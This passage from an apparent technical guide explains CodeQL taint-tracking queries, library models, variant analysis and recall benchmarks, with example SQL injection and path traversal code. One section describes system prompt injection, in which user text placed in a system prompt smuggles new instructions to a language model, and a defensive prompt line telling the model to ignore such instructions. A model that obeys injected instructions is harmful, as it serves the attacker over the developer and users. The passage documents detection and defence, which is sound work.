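This means that `exprs` has a row with child *e*, parent *seq* and index *i*, for some kind *k*. None of the three variables is fixed as an input or an output, so the engine can start from a sequence and find its parts, or start from an expression and find the sequence that contains it. Replacing `i` with an underscore gives all the parts at once, and `count` uses this to find how many there are.

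Suppose a file contains this statement:

```
attempts = 0, isAdmin == false;
```

In the first round, `valueDiscarded` gains the whole sequence, which is a complete statement, and `attempts = 0`, which isn't the last part of the sequence. In the second round, it gains `isAdmin == false`, the last part, because the whole sequence is now in the relation. The third round adds nothing. The query then removes `attempts = 0` and the whole sequence that contains it, because the assignment changes a variable and so neither expression is pure. It reports only `isAdmin == false`.

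The definition of purity affects what the query misses. The library treats every expression as impure unless a rule marks it as pure, as rules do for literal values and for comparisons whose parts are all pure. This default avoids false alerts about code that does something useful, but it lowers recall. Without a rule for reading an object's property, the query would miss `user.isAdmin == false;`, even though it's the same mistake.

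### Measured speed and scale

Hajiyev and colleagues tested CodeQuest on four open source Java programs, using a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. Before running any queries, CodeQuest had to load each program into the database:

| Program | Lines of code | Compiling | Loading, SQL Server | Loading, DB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta Regexp | 3,265 | 1 s | 7 s | 12 s |
| JFreeChart | 92,916 | 15 s | 1 min 29 s | 3 min 25 s |
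| abc with Polyglot | 133,496 | 28 s | 2 min 41 s | 6 min 12 s |
| Eclipse | 1,607,982 | 9 min 23 s | 44 min 45 s | 1 h 34 min 46 s |

Loading a program took 5 to 7 times as long as compiling it when the database was SQL Server, and 11 to 14 times as long when it was DB2. This ratio didn't grow with the size of the program, which suggests that the method can handle large programs. After an edit, CodeQuest reloaded only the affected files. When the researchers renamed a package in JFreeChart, CodeQuest updated 185 files within 30 seconds, while JQuery, the leading rival tool for Java, took more than five minutes.

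Queries took much less time than loading. Checking a project-specific coding rule in abc took 2.7 seconds on DB2. Turning off the database's optimiser raised that to 5 seconds, a far smaller slowdown than the hundredfold one in the search for unreachable methods. XSB, an optimised Prolog system, beat CodeQuest on three general queries that the researchers had hand-tuned for XSB. But XSB's times rose much faster as programs grew, and it could load Eclipse only on a machine with 4 GB of memory.

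Avgustinov and colleagues timed their QL version of the Error Prone checks on Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. The checks took 201 seconds in total, or about two seconds each. An experienced QL programmer had written the QL version in about a month. The team also ran four queries of four to eight lines each on OpenJDK, a version of Java with 2.5 million lines of code. Each query took between 0.1 and 5 seconds.

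These times are encouraging for anyone who checks large changes, but they are mostly for simple queries. Error Prone looks for common mistakes, and Avgustinov and colleagues call such checks shallow. They report that customers ran deeper security analyses every day on programs with millions of lines of code, but don't say how long those analyses took. Following untrusted data through a whole program creates many more intermediate rows, so a full security scan of Hadoop could take much longer than 201 seconds, even without counting the time to build the database.

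### Other Datalog engines for program analysis

Two engines that correctly evaluate the same rules on the same facts produce the same rows, so the choice of engine affects time and memory but not which flaws the query finds. In practice, systems also differ in their rules and facts, because research groups built them for different jobs. Several were designed for pointer analysis, which works out the objects each variable in a program could refer to.

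| System | Main purpose | How it evaluates rules |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Searching source code in many languages | Translates QL into Datalog and completes one layer at a time |
| bddbddb | Pointer analysis of large programs | Stores relations as binary decision diagrams, which represent many similar rows compactly, and combines whole sets at once |
| Doop | Pointer and taint analysis of compiled Java programs | Passes its rules to a separate Datalog engine, originally the commercial system LogicBlox |
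| Soufflé | Large analyses of the kind Doop performs | Turns the rules into a C++ program, then compiles and runs it |
| Glean | Code navigation and other developer tools at Meta | Derives rows when a query needs them, or derives them in advance and stores them |

In 2006, Hajiyev and colleagues thought it would work well to combine an ordinary database for everyday code queries with decision diagrams for deeper analysis. Semmle instead built a single engine for both. Doop's developers wrote their whole analysis in Datalog, while bddbddb's developers used Datalog for the core and other languages for the rest. To distinguish between calls to the same function from different places, Doop creates a new value for each combination of calls, as Schäfer and colleagues describe. Plain Datalog can't create new values.

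Translating rules into C++ can make them run faster. *Making Formulog Fast* (2024) reports an experiment with Formulog, a language that adds ordinary functions and a logic solver to Datalog. The researchers translated the Datalog part of each program into Soufflé, which compiled it to C++. On average, the compiled programs ran 2.2 times as fast as they did in Formulog's own interpreter, which executes rules directly. The largest gain was 4.3 times as fast, and at least one program ran no faster.

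## Describing a vulnerability as a path of untrusted data

The query for useless expressions only needed to examine an expression and the code around it. The flaw in the shop's search page lies in the connection between line 8, which reads the customer's words, and line 11, which runs the command. Neither line is wrong by itself. Many other security flaws have the same form, so CodeQL describes them all using sources, sinks and barriers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink is a place where that data can do harm. A barrier is a check or conversion between them that makes the data safe. The query checks whether data can get from a source to a sink without passing a barrier.

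| Flaw | Source | Sink | Possible barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Value from a web form | Text of a database command | Conversion to a whole number |
| Command injection | Value in a web request | Command for the operating system | Check against a fixed list of commands |
| Path traversal | File name in a web request | Call that opens a file | Check that the full path stays inside one folder |
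| XML external entity injection | Body of a web request | XML parser | Setting that stops the parser from loading outside content |

In path traversal, an attacker sends a file name such as `../../passwords.txt` to reach files outside the folder that the program is meant to share. In the XML flaw, the attacker's document contains a reference that makes the parser fetch a private file or address. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an XML case, CVE-2025-27136, where the fix only changed a parser setting. The request still reaches the parser after the fix, so a query that doesn't recognise the setting as a barrier will still report the flaw.

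### The question as rules

If the relation `step` contains the links of the data flow graph, and `source`, `sink` and `barrier` mark places, or nodes, in it, three Datalog rules find the dangerous paths:

```
reaches(S, S) :- source(S).
reaches(S, M) :- reaches(S, N), step(N, M), not barrier(M).
alert(S, K)   :- reaches(S, K), sink(K).
```

Every source reaches itself. If data from source S reaches node N and there is a step from N to M, the data also reaches M, unless M is a barrier. An alert is a source paired with a sink that it reaches. The second rule is recursive, so the engine applies it in rounds, as it did for `path`. The rule can use "not" with `barrier` because `barrier` doesn't depend on `reaches`.

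An older version of CodeQL's Python library expressed most of the description of such a path in one condition, which GitHub's *CodeQL library for Python* gives as `src.getASuccessor*() = sink`. The star means any number of steps.

### A query for the search page

In today's CodeQL, the query's writer defines the sources, sinks and barriers, and a library supplies the recursion. This query looks for SQL injection in the shop's code:

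```ql
/**
 * @name Browser input in an SQL command
 * @kind path-problem
 * @problem.severity error
 * @id shop/sql-injection
 */

import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.TaintTracking
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow
import semmle.python.Concepts
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.RemoteFlowSources
import ShopFlow::PathGraph

module ShopConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  // Source: any data that arrives over the network.
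  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node instanceof RemoteFlowSource
  }

  // Sink: the text of an SQL command, but no other argument of the call.
  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node = any(SqlExecution e).getSql()
  }

  // Barrier: the result of the shop's own cleaning function.
  predicate isBarrier(DataFlow::Node node) {
    node.(DataFlow::CallCfgNode).getFunction().asExpr().(Name).getId() =
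      "only_letters"
  }
}

// Apply the recursive rules to these definitions.
module ShopFlow = TaintTracking::Global<ShopConfig>;

// Report each sink together with the path that leads to it.
from ShopFlow::PathNode source, ShopFlow::PathNode sink
where ShopFlow::flowPath(source, sink)
select sink.getNode(), source, sink,
  "This SQL command contains $@.", source.getNode(), "text from the browser"
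```

The comment at the top controls how CodeQL presents the results, and `path-problem` makes it show the whole path. CodeQL's library defines the classes `RemoteFlowSource` for network input and `SqlExecution` for calls that run SQL. They cover every web framework and database library that GitHub has modelled.

`only_letters` stands for a function elsewhere in the shop's code that deletes everything except letters and spaces. Without the barrier, CodeQL would follow a search term through that function and flag a safe command as vulnerable. But the query identifies the function only by its name, so it would still treat its output as safe if a coding agent rewrote the function badly.

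In the message, `$@` becomes a link to the source. An older way of writing such links no longer works, according to GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.2 adds Swift 6.3.3 and Kotlin 2.4.10 support* (2026). Queries adapted from old articles or written by a language model may also define sources and sinks the previous way, as a class called `TaintTracking::Configuration`. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* describes the older library as deprecated and gives its removal date as December 2024.

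### Tracing the alert

The query gives one alert on the original handler, at `sql` on line 11. The table below lists the nodes on the path, with the expression numbers from the earlier table in brackets. CodeQL's display may merge some of the steps.

| Line | Node | How the data gets there | Value unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `request` | Source | |
| 8 | `request` (3) | The function uses the imported name | yes |
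| 8 | `request.args` (2) | Part of an untrusted request | no |
| 8 | `request.args["q"]` (1) | Item in an untrusted collection | no |
| 8 | `term` | Assignment | yes |
| 9 | `term` (8) | Use of the variable | yes |
| 9 | `"SELECT … '" + term` (6) | Joining | no |
| 9 | the whole command (5) | Joining | no |
| 9 | `sql` | Assignment | yes |
| 11 | `sql` (13) | Use of the variable, at a sink | yes |

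The path starts at the import on line 2, which may surprise a reviewer who expects it to start where the program reads the search term. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) explains that the Flask model marks the point where the program imports `flask.request`. The reviewer can usually go straight to line 9, where the customer's words become part of the command.

Four of the nine steps produce a new value. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, whereas taint tracking also follows values derived from it. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where `x` is untrusted. Both analyses report uses of `x`, but only taint tracking reports uses of `y`. If the shop's query used `DataFlow::Global` instead of `TaintTracking::Global`, the path would end at `request` on line 8 and there would be no alert.

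Taint tracking isn't always the better choice. A query for fixed encryption keys looks for a constant in the source code that the program uses as a key. If the program first combines the constant with data that varies, the result is no longer fixed. For this reason, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 improves analysis accuracy and framework coverage* (2026) reports that the Rust version of that query now treats arithmetic and joining strings as barriers. Joining strings preserves the danger in SQL injection but usually removes it here, so the query's writer has to decide which steps pass taint on.

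### Why the parameterised version gives no alert

The usual fix for SQL injection is to send the command and the customer's words to the database separately:

```python
 8      term = request.args["q"]
 9      sql = "SELECT name FROM products WHERE name = ?"
10      db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
11      rows = db.execute(sql, (term,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the search term. SQLite treats the term as plain text, so a quotation mark in it can't end the text early or add a second command.

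The new handler has no barrier and `term` is still untrusted, but the query raises no alert because `term` no longer reaches a sink. Most Python database libraries follow a shared standard, PEP 249, and CodeQL's model of it defines `getSql` as the first argument of `execute`. That argument now comes from fixed text on line 9. The search term goes into the second argument, which isn't a sink. If `isSink` accepted every argument of `execute`, the query would report the safe handler too.

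The same definition can make the query miss a mistake. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for CodeQL's own SQL injection query, has a Django example in which the programmer puts quotation marks around the placeholder. GitHub marks this as unsafe because most database libraries add their own quotation marks, and the two pairs cancel each other out. The shop's query would not flag this code, because the command is still fixed text and the user's value is still in the second argument.

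### Flow within and between functions

Local flow analysis tracks data within one function. It's quick and fairly precise, and it can find, for example, calls to `execute` that receive something other than fixed text. GitHub uses a query of this kind to shorten the list of calls a reviewer has to read, but the query doesn't establish that the text came from a user.

Global flow also follows values between functions and through the properties of objects. It is needed to trace data through the shop's earlier search code, which was spread over three files. Global flow takes much more time and memory and is less accurate, partly because the function a call refers to may not be known until the program runs. Values stored on objects are also hard to follow. Python classes often store a value on `self` in one method and use it in another, and CodeQL's tracking of Python types began to follow such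 values across methods only in July 2026, with GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026).

Global analysis also has to match calls with returns. Suppose the shop has a function that removes spaces from both ends of a text, and calls it twice:

```python
def tidy(text):
    return text.strip()

shown = tidy(request.args["q"])
label = tidy("new arrivals")
db.execute("SELECT name FROM products WHERE label = '" + label + "'")
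```

The command contains only fixed text. But if the graph simply had steps from each argument into `tidy` and from `tidy` back to each caller, the search term could enter `tidy` through the call that sets `shown` and return through the call that sets `label`. The query would then report an SQL injection that can't happen.

One solution is to work out once whether data that enters a function can come out in its result, and then use that fact at every call:

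```
step(A, C) :- call(C, F, A), passes(F).
```

Here C is a call to function F with argument A, and `passes(F)` means that data can flow from F's argument to its result. The rule connects each argument only to the result of its own call, so the search term reaches `shown` but not `label`. A separate rule has to carry data into the function, in case there's a sink inside, without letting that data leave through another call. CodeQL's older Python library handled this by recording a context with each node on a path, as GitHub's *Module TaintTracking* shows.

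### Library models

The engine can work out `passes` for `tidy` because the code database contains `tidy`'s code. If the database doesn't contain a library's code, as with `sqlite3`, the engine needs a library model. A model's rows can mark a call's result as a source, mark its argument as a sink, or summarise how data flows through the call.

The software company Tweag (2025) gives the example of `sarge`, a Python library whose `run` function executes operating system commands. CodeQL had no model for it, so its built-in queries missed command injection through `sarge.run`. A team can add the missing row in a data file, without writing any QL:

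```yaml
extensions:
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/python-all
      extensible: sinkModel
    data:
      - ["sarge", "Member[run].Argument[0]", "command-injection"]
  - addsTo:
      pack: codeql/python-all
      extensible: summaryModel
    data:
      - ["shoptext", "Member[tidy]", "Argument[0]", "ReturnValue", "taint"]
```

The `sarge` row makes the first argument of `sarge.run` a sink for command injection. The other row is for a version of the shop where `tidy` has moved into a separate package named `shoptext`. It marks the function's result as untrusted when the first argument contains untrusted data, as `passes` did above. The columns are the same as in GitHub's *Customizing Library Models for JavaScript*, which warns that the format may still change.

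CodeQL generally does not track untrusted data through a library call that has no summary. If the search page passed `term` through `shoptext.tidy` before line 9 and that function had no summary, the path would end at that call. CodeQL would no longer raise the alert, even though the page would be just as easy to attack.

GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 5* examines a real program built with Gradio, a Python library for web interfaces. The program let users upload a settings file and loaded it with `pickle.load`, which can run code hidden in the file. A CodeQL user's taint query for this flaw found nothing, even though `isSource` and `isSink` each matched the right place. A partial path query, which shows how far data gets from a source, revealed that the path stopped where the program read the uploaded file's `name`, because CodeQL doesn't treat every part of an untrusted object as untrusted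 by default. After the author added a step for `name`, the path stopped again at `open`, because someone who controls a file's name doesn't usually control its contents. In this program the attacker controlled both, and adding a second step produced the alert. The author warns that the step for `name` is too broad for everyday use, since it applies to any object with a `name`.

Detection therefore depends on these lists as much as on the logic, and gaps in them can last for years. Go 1.21 introduced the standard logging package `log/slog` in August 2023, but CodeQL had no models for it until version 2.26.0 in July 2026. For almost three years, the queries that look for passwords in log files didn't recognise the package's functions as sinks. The same CodeQL release added the parameters of Razor Pages, a way of building websites in C#, as sources. Until then, the C# query for SQL injection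 could miss a flaw that started in one of those parameters, however simple the rest of the path was.

Wang and colleagues measured how much better queries can perform when their sources, sinks, barriers and extra steps are chosen for a specific flaw. Their tool, QLCoder, uses a language model to write such a query in CodeQL for a single CVE. On 176 CVEs in Java projects, they report an F1 score of 0.7 for these queries and 0.073 for CodeQL's general ones. F1 combines recall and precision on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison strongly favours QLCoder, which was given the description and fix of each flaw. But both sets of queries ran on the same engine, so the engine doesn't explain the general queries' lower score.

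GitHub began using language models to write library models in 2023. GitHub's *CodeQL team uses AI to power vulnerability detection in code* credits this work with more recognised sinks and with the discovery of CVE-2023-35947, a path traversal flaw in the build tool Gradle. Teams can now also add barriers as rows of data. InfoQ's *GitHub Enhances CodeQL with Declarative Security Modeling for Faster, More Flexible Analysis* (2026) describes one kind of row for functions that clean data and another for checks that approve it. These rows need more care than the others because a wrong barrier hides real flaws, while a missing one causes a false alarm that someone will probably notice.

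A reviewer can look for gaps before trusting a result. This query lists every place where CodeQL recognises network input:

```ql
import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.RemoteFlowSources

from RemoteFlowSource source
select source, "Untrusted data enters here."
```

If an agent adds a page that reads user input through another library, and that input isn't in the list of sources, queries that use the list can't start a path from it. Another CodeQL query lists the calls to outside libraries that receive untrusted data, which helps to find missing sinks and summaries. GitHub mentions a researcher who used this query to find, in 20 minutes, a way to run code in pgAdmin, a database management tool, without logging in.

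### Flaws that don't need a path

Some mistakes are visible in a single call. When a Python program fetches a web page with the `requests` library, it normally checks the server's certificate to make sure that it has reached the right server. A programmer who gets a certificate error can silence it by adding `verify=False`, and an attacker on the network can then impersonate the server. No untrusted data has to reach the call for it to be unsafe, so a short query is enough:

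```ql
import python
import semmle.python.ApiGraphs

from API::CallNode call
where
  call = API::moduleImport("requests").getMember("get").getACall() and
  call.getArgByName("verify").asExpr() instanceof False
select call, "This request does not check the server's certificate."
```

This version finds `False` only when it is written directly in the call. If the program stores `False` in a variable first, the query needs local flow to find it. GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python* lists a ready-made query for this flaw, "Request without certificate validation".

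A query can also describe weak hashing as a path of data. Websites use a hash function to turn each password into a code, so that they don't have to store the password itself. MD5 is an old hash function that attackers can now defeat easily. A query that reported every call to MD5 would also flag harmless uses, such as spotting duplicate photos. CodeQL's Swift queries for weak hashing therefore treat hash functions as sinks and look for passwords or other sensitive data that reach them.

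Queries can also examine the files that control a build. The query `actions/unpinned-tag` looks for GitHub Actions workflows that refer to a third-party component by a label such as `v2`, which the component's owner can later move to different code. GitHub (2026) extended the query in September to cover entire workflows that a project reuses from elsewhere.

### Query suites

Most teams run a suite of queries rather than choosing them one at a time. A suite is a file that selects queries by properties such as name, severity and precision. CodeQL's SQL injection query for Python, for example, has a security severity of 8.8 out of 10 and a precision rating of "high".

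GitHub's *CodeQL query suites* describes two built-in security suites. The default suite contains queries that rarely raise false alarms. The `security-extended` suite adds queries with somewhat lower precision and severity, so it finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms. In version 2.26.0, the default suite had 497 queries for 170 CWEs across all languages, and the extended suite added 131 queries and 32 CWEs. Code that passes the default suite has therefore not been checked for some types of weakness that CodeQL has queries for. A third suite, `security-and-quality`, adds checks for reliability and maintainability.

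The default suite makes sense for scanning every small change, because people start to ignore alerts if most of them are wrong. The extended suite seems the better choice before the first release of a large amount of AI-written code. Someone has to read through the extra false alarms, but missing a flaw would probably be worse.

### Adding a new class of flaw

Programs that use language models can have a flaw much like SQL injection. A developer gives the model a system prompt, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. In an example from GitHub's *System prompt injection*, a program builds this prompt by joining "You are a helpful assistant. Act as a " to a word from the web request. A user can send new instructions instead of a word such as "pirate", and the program will pass them to the model as if the developer had written them. This type of weakness is CWE-1427.

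In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) introduced an experimental query for prompt injection in Python. In June, a GitHub developer, BazookaMusic, drafted two queries for JavaScript and TypeScript. BazookaMusic (2026) explains in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* that a single query would have made the serious alerts hard to find among harmless ones. User text should not reach the system prompt, so a path that ends there is probably a mistake, but a path that ends in a user message may be intended.

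A month later, CodeQL 2.26.0 included `js/system-prompt-injection` in its default suite, with high precision. The recursive rules stayed the same, and the query could reuse the existing models of web requests. The new part was mostly a list of sinks, the places where the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google libraries accept system prompts and tool descriptions. Compiling the list required some judgement. For example, one of OpenAI's older functions takes a single prompt that doesn't separate the developer's text from the user's. GitHub first classed it as a sink for system prompts, then moved it to the list for user prompts.

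GitHub recommends two fixes. The program can compare the user's word with a fixed list of permitted ones, which acts as a barrier, or it can put the word in a user message. The second fix resembles the parameterised version of the search page, because the untrusted text ends up in a place that isn't a sink for this query. But it gives weaker protection, because SQLite never runs a parameter as a command, whereas a language model may still follow instructions in a user message. GitHub's corrected example therefore adds a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to adopt the persona but ignore any other instructions in it. CodeQL can confirm that the user's text stays out of the system prompt, but not that the model will follow that sentence.

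## Searching many codebases for a known flaw

A query written for one program can also run on others. Security researchers use this for variant analysis, in which they turn a known flaw into a query and search for similar flaws. Someone still has to find and understand the first flaw, but a machine can then repeat the search on thousands of programs.

### From one flaw to a general query

Suppose the online shop belongs to a company with 300 repositories, each holding the code of one project. A reviewer has confirmed the SQL injection in the shop's search page and wants to know whether the same mistake exists elsewhere. The reviewer can:

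1. Keep a copy of the code from before and after the fix.
2. Write a query that raises an alert on the flawed version.
3. Run the query on the fixed version, which should give no alert.
4. Generalise the query by removing details that belong only to this program.
5. Run it on the other repositories.
6. Sort the alerts into real flaws and false alarms, and correct the query if many false alarms have the same cause.

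Step 3 tests whether the query distinguishes dangerous code from safe code. The shop's query passes because it flags the original handler but not the parameterised one. But a useless query that looked for a plus sign in any function named `search` would also pass. So the reviewer should also try the query on a few rewrites of the flaw, such as one that reads the search term from a form and has a different function name.

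The shop's query needs two changes before it can run elsewhere. The reviewer should remove the barrier for `only_letters`, because a function with that name in another repository may not clean anything. The query may also need another sink. If the company's other projects send their database commands through a shared package called `shopdb`, and CodeQL has no model for it, the new definition would be:

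```ql
// Also needs: import semmle.python.ApiGraphs
predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node node) {
  node = any(SqlExecution e).getSql()
  or
  node = API::moduleImport("shopdb").getMember("run").getACall().getArg(0)
}
```

### Running one query on many repositories

Since March 2023, GitHub has offered a service for large searches, described in its *Multi-repository variant analysis* (2023). The user chooses a query and a list of up to 1,000 repositories in a code editor, and GitHub runs the query on its own machines. GitHub's *Running CodeQL queries at scale with multi-repository variant analysis* describes ready-made lists of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 public repositories for each language. Trail of Bits' *Introducing mrva, a terminal-first approach to CodeQL multi-repo variant analysis* (2025) presents a similar tool that runs entirely on the user's computer.

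GitHub's service searches only repositories that already have a CodeQL database. The results page shows which repositories had none, and the reviewer should check it before concluding that the company's other 299 projects are free of the flaw.

Sorting the alerts often takes longer than running the query. Grouping them by cause helps, because one misunderstanding of the code can produce thousands of false alarms. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran CodeQL on gpac, a multimedia program written in C. CodeQL raised 6,345 alerts about pointers that might be null (point to nothing). Of these, 4,827 came from a single convention in the project. The programmers don't check for a null pointer after calling certain functions, because those functions never return one when used as intended.

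A query that raises many false alarms bothers everyone who receives its alerts, so a team needs a quick way to withdraw it. GitHub publishes the queries it uses on its own code as a package, and it once removed such a query in less than 15 minutes.

Until someone has reviewed the alerts, their number is a poor guide to how many flaws exist. Chainguard's *Project Safe Source* describes a CodeQL scan of more than 1,000 open source projects that found 1,878 potential vulnerabilities in 226 of them. The company was looking for flaws it could fix automatically, and the 1,878 are candidates for repair, not confirmed flaws.

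### A campaign against one path traversal flaw

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, describe a search in which the researchers did confirm the flaws. They looked for a common mistake in small web servers written in JavaScript, which a simplified version shows:

```javascript
const wanted = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
const file = path.join(process.cwd(), wanted);
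response.end(fs.readFileSync(file));
```

The server joins the location of its shared folder to the path in the web address, then sends back whatever file it finds there. If the folder is `/home/myapp/`, a request for `../../etc/passwd` returns the system file `/etc/passwd`.

The researchers had found this flaw in two prominent projects and wanted to know how many others had it. They used GitHub's code search to find files with the right keywords and the static analysis tool Semgrep to check for a path from the web address to the file. Their system then started each flagged program in an isolated environment, placed a file with random contents outside the shared folder, and tried to read it through the web server. The system confirmed the flaw if the server returned the file's contents.

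| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects with matching keywords | 40,546 |
| Files in those projects with matching keywords | 41,870 |
| Files that Semgrep flagged | 8,397 |
| Flagged files that the system could run | 4,489 |
| Successful attacks | 1,756 |
| Full reports sent to maintainers | 464 |
| Projects fixed | 63 |

The attacks succeeded on 39% of the files that ran. The other 3,908 flagged files didn't start automatically. The researchers manually ran the 30 of these with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and 9 had the flaw. The search also missed some projects because GitHub returned at most 1,000 results for each set of keywords, a limit the researchers could only partly work around.

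Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them. Using GPT-4, the system produced 1,600 patches that passed its tests, but maintainers fixed only 14% of the projects for which they received a full report. The rate was higher, 13 out of 31, for very popular projects that the researchers contacted privately. Some maintainers said they used the code only for development, and two thought the report was spam. A company searching its own repositories has an advantage because it can require its teams to fix the flaws.

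The campaign used Semgrep for the search, so its figures don't measure CodeQL's accuracy. CodeQL had a smaller role in verifying the patches. A custom query counted the checks on the requested path before and after each patch to confirm that GPT-4 had added a check.

### Do language models repeat the same flaw?

Variant analysis would suit AI-written code especially well if models tend to repeat the same mistakes. Many developers use the same few models, so one recurring mistake could put the same flaw in thousands of unrelated projects. One query could then find many of the copies, even if their variable names differ.

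Akhoundali and colleagues found that chatbots did repeat the path traversal flaw. They asked eight versions of popular chatbots, ten times each, to write a file server without outside libraries, and then attacked the results:

| Request | Answers with the flaw, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 |
| Follow-up request to make that server secure | 42 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 |

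GPT-3.5 and one version of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a secure server. The flaw probably came from code written by people. The oldest copy the researchers found was from 2010, and it later spread through Stack Overflow and several courses. Some developers warned that the code was unsafe, but others tested it and disagreed, probably because browsers remove the `../` from an address before sending it. An attacker can use a program that leaves it in.

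This is good evidence that a language model can learn an insecure pattern and reproduce it widely. But it covers only one flaw, in code written by chatbots now several generations old, in response to a request that ruled out ready-made libraries. Current models may no longer make this mistake, and may repeat others that nobody has noticed. If a reviewer finds a flaw in a coding agent's work, it therefore makes sense to search for it in every other repository where the agent has worked.

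### How many known flaws CodeQL finds

The standard CodeQL queries were generalised from known flaws, so anyone relying on them needs to know how well they generalise. Researchers test this by scanning old versions of programs that contain published CVEs. One widely used collection, CWE-Bench-Java, comes from *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) and contains 120 Java projects, each with one known vulnerability. The projects average 300,000 lines of code. A flaw counts as found if at least one reported path passes through code that the fix later changed.

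CodeQL found 27 of the 120 flaws. IRIS, which combines CodeQL with a language model, found 55 when it used GPT-4:

| Type of flaw | Known flaws | CodeQL | IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 120 | 27 | 55 |

In cross-site scripting, a website is made to run an attacker's script in another visitor's browser. In code injection, a program runs an attacker's text as part of its own code. CodeQL found 40% of the path traversal flaws but only 5 of the other 65, so its overall recall depends heavily on the mix of flaws in the test. Other tools did no better, with Snyk finding 23 flaws, SpotBugs 4 and Infer none.

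Other tests have given both higher and lower figures. In *QLPro* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), CodeQL found 24 of 62 confirmed vulnerabilities in ten popular Java projects, or 39%. In the tests by Li, Jiang and colleagues, it found 22 of 155 flaws in Java, or 14%, and 15 of 110 in C and C++. The Java tests overlap, since 105 of the 155 flaws came from CWE-Bench-Java.

These figures may understate how much CodeQL helps in practice. Developers who already scan their code with CodeQL can fix the flaws it finds before release, so those flaws never become CVEs. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't expect the standard queries to find most of the serious flaws in a large Java program.

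Missing models are a major reason for the low recall. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested CodeQL on 50 memory leaks, cases where a C or C++ program reserves memory and never releases it. CodeQL found only 3, partly because many projects have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory. When the researchers gave it a list of those functions, it found 28. It still missed 22, often because its queries stop tracking memory once the program stores it in a field of an object. Finding those leaks requires changing the query's logic as well as the list.

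### Why counts and F1 scores differ

The same results can look much worse as F1 scores. On CWE-Bench-Java, CodeQL found 22.5% of the flaws but had an average F1 score of 0.076. IRIS with GPT-4 found 45.8% and scored 0.177.

For precision *P* and recall *R*, the formula is:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Each project in this test has one known flaw, so *R* is 1 if the tool finds it and 0 if it doesn't. If CodeQL reports ten paths in a project and one passes through the code that the fix changed, the flaw counts as found and adds one to the total. But *P* is 0.1, so the project's F1 score is only 0.18. If CodeQL misses the flaw, the project's F1 score is 0.

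The researchers then average the scores over all 120 projects. CodeQL missed the flaw in 93 of them, so its scores in the other 27 must average about 0.34 to give 0.076 overall. The low average comes from both the missed flaws and the extra alerts in projects where CodeQL did find the flaw.

The formula also counts every path that misses the known flaw as a false alarm, even if it leads to a real flaw that nobody has reported. By this measure, 85% of IRIS's alerts in an average project were false. Li, Dutta and Naik examined 50 of its alerts by hand and judged that 27 pointed to code an attacker might be able to exploit, which would make 46% of that sample false.

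The count is more useful than the F1 score for deciding whether to release a program, because it estimates how many flaws the scan will miss. The F1 score also reflects the work of reading false alerts, but a low score doesn't show whether a tool misses flaws or raises too many false alerts.

### Labelling library calls with IRIS

IRIS uses a language model to fill gaps in CodeQL's lists of sources and sinks. It leaves the tracking of data to CodeQL and works in four stages:

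1. CodeQL lists the outside library functions that a program calls, along with the program's own public functions.
2. The language model labels these as sources, sinks or neither for one type of flaw. It sees their names, their types and sometimes their documentation.
3. IRIS inserts the labels into a ready-made CodeQL query for that type of flaw and runs it.
4. The language model reads the code along each reported path and removes the alerts it considers false.

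Li, Dutta and Naik illustrate this with CVE-2021-41269, a code injection flaw in the Java library cron-utils. The library checks text from the user and, if the text is invalid, copies it into an error message. It then passes the message to `buildConstraintViolationWithTemplate`, which runs any expression in it. CodeQL missed the flaw because its lists lacked the source and the sink. Once the language model had identified both, CodeQL could connect them. The query reported eight paths, and the model rejected five of them.

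The researchers also tested GPT-4's source and sink labels separately. With GPT-4's sources and CodeQL's sinks, the system found 36 of the 120 flaws. With CodeQL's sources and GPT-4's sinks, it found 24, fewer than CodeQL's 27. With both from GPT-4, it found 55. A path needs both a source and a sink, so a longer list of sinks is of little use if the program's sources are missing.

IRIS can also find flaws that nobody has reported. It found four in the latest versions of 30 Java projects, none of which CodeQL detected by itself. But it can raise far too many alerts. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 on 12 current Java projects, where it averaged 232 alerts per project, and they estimated that 98% were false. CodeQL averaged about 7 alerts per project on a slightly larger set, 77% of them false. An AI agent made most of these judgements, and people who checked a sample of 621 agreed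 with 94% of them. The 98% estimate is much worse than the 46% from the hand check of 50 alerts, partly because that check counted an alert as correct if it showed any potential for attack.

With a newer language model, IRIS raised fewer alerts but also found fewer flaws. Of the 105 known flaws in CWE-Bench-Java, it found 43 with GPT-4 and 33 with GPT-5.4, while its alerts fell from 801 to 443. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that IRIS's fixed sequence of steps limits recall more than the model does. In the same tests, general coding agents that searched the code without such a sequence found more flaws.

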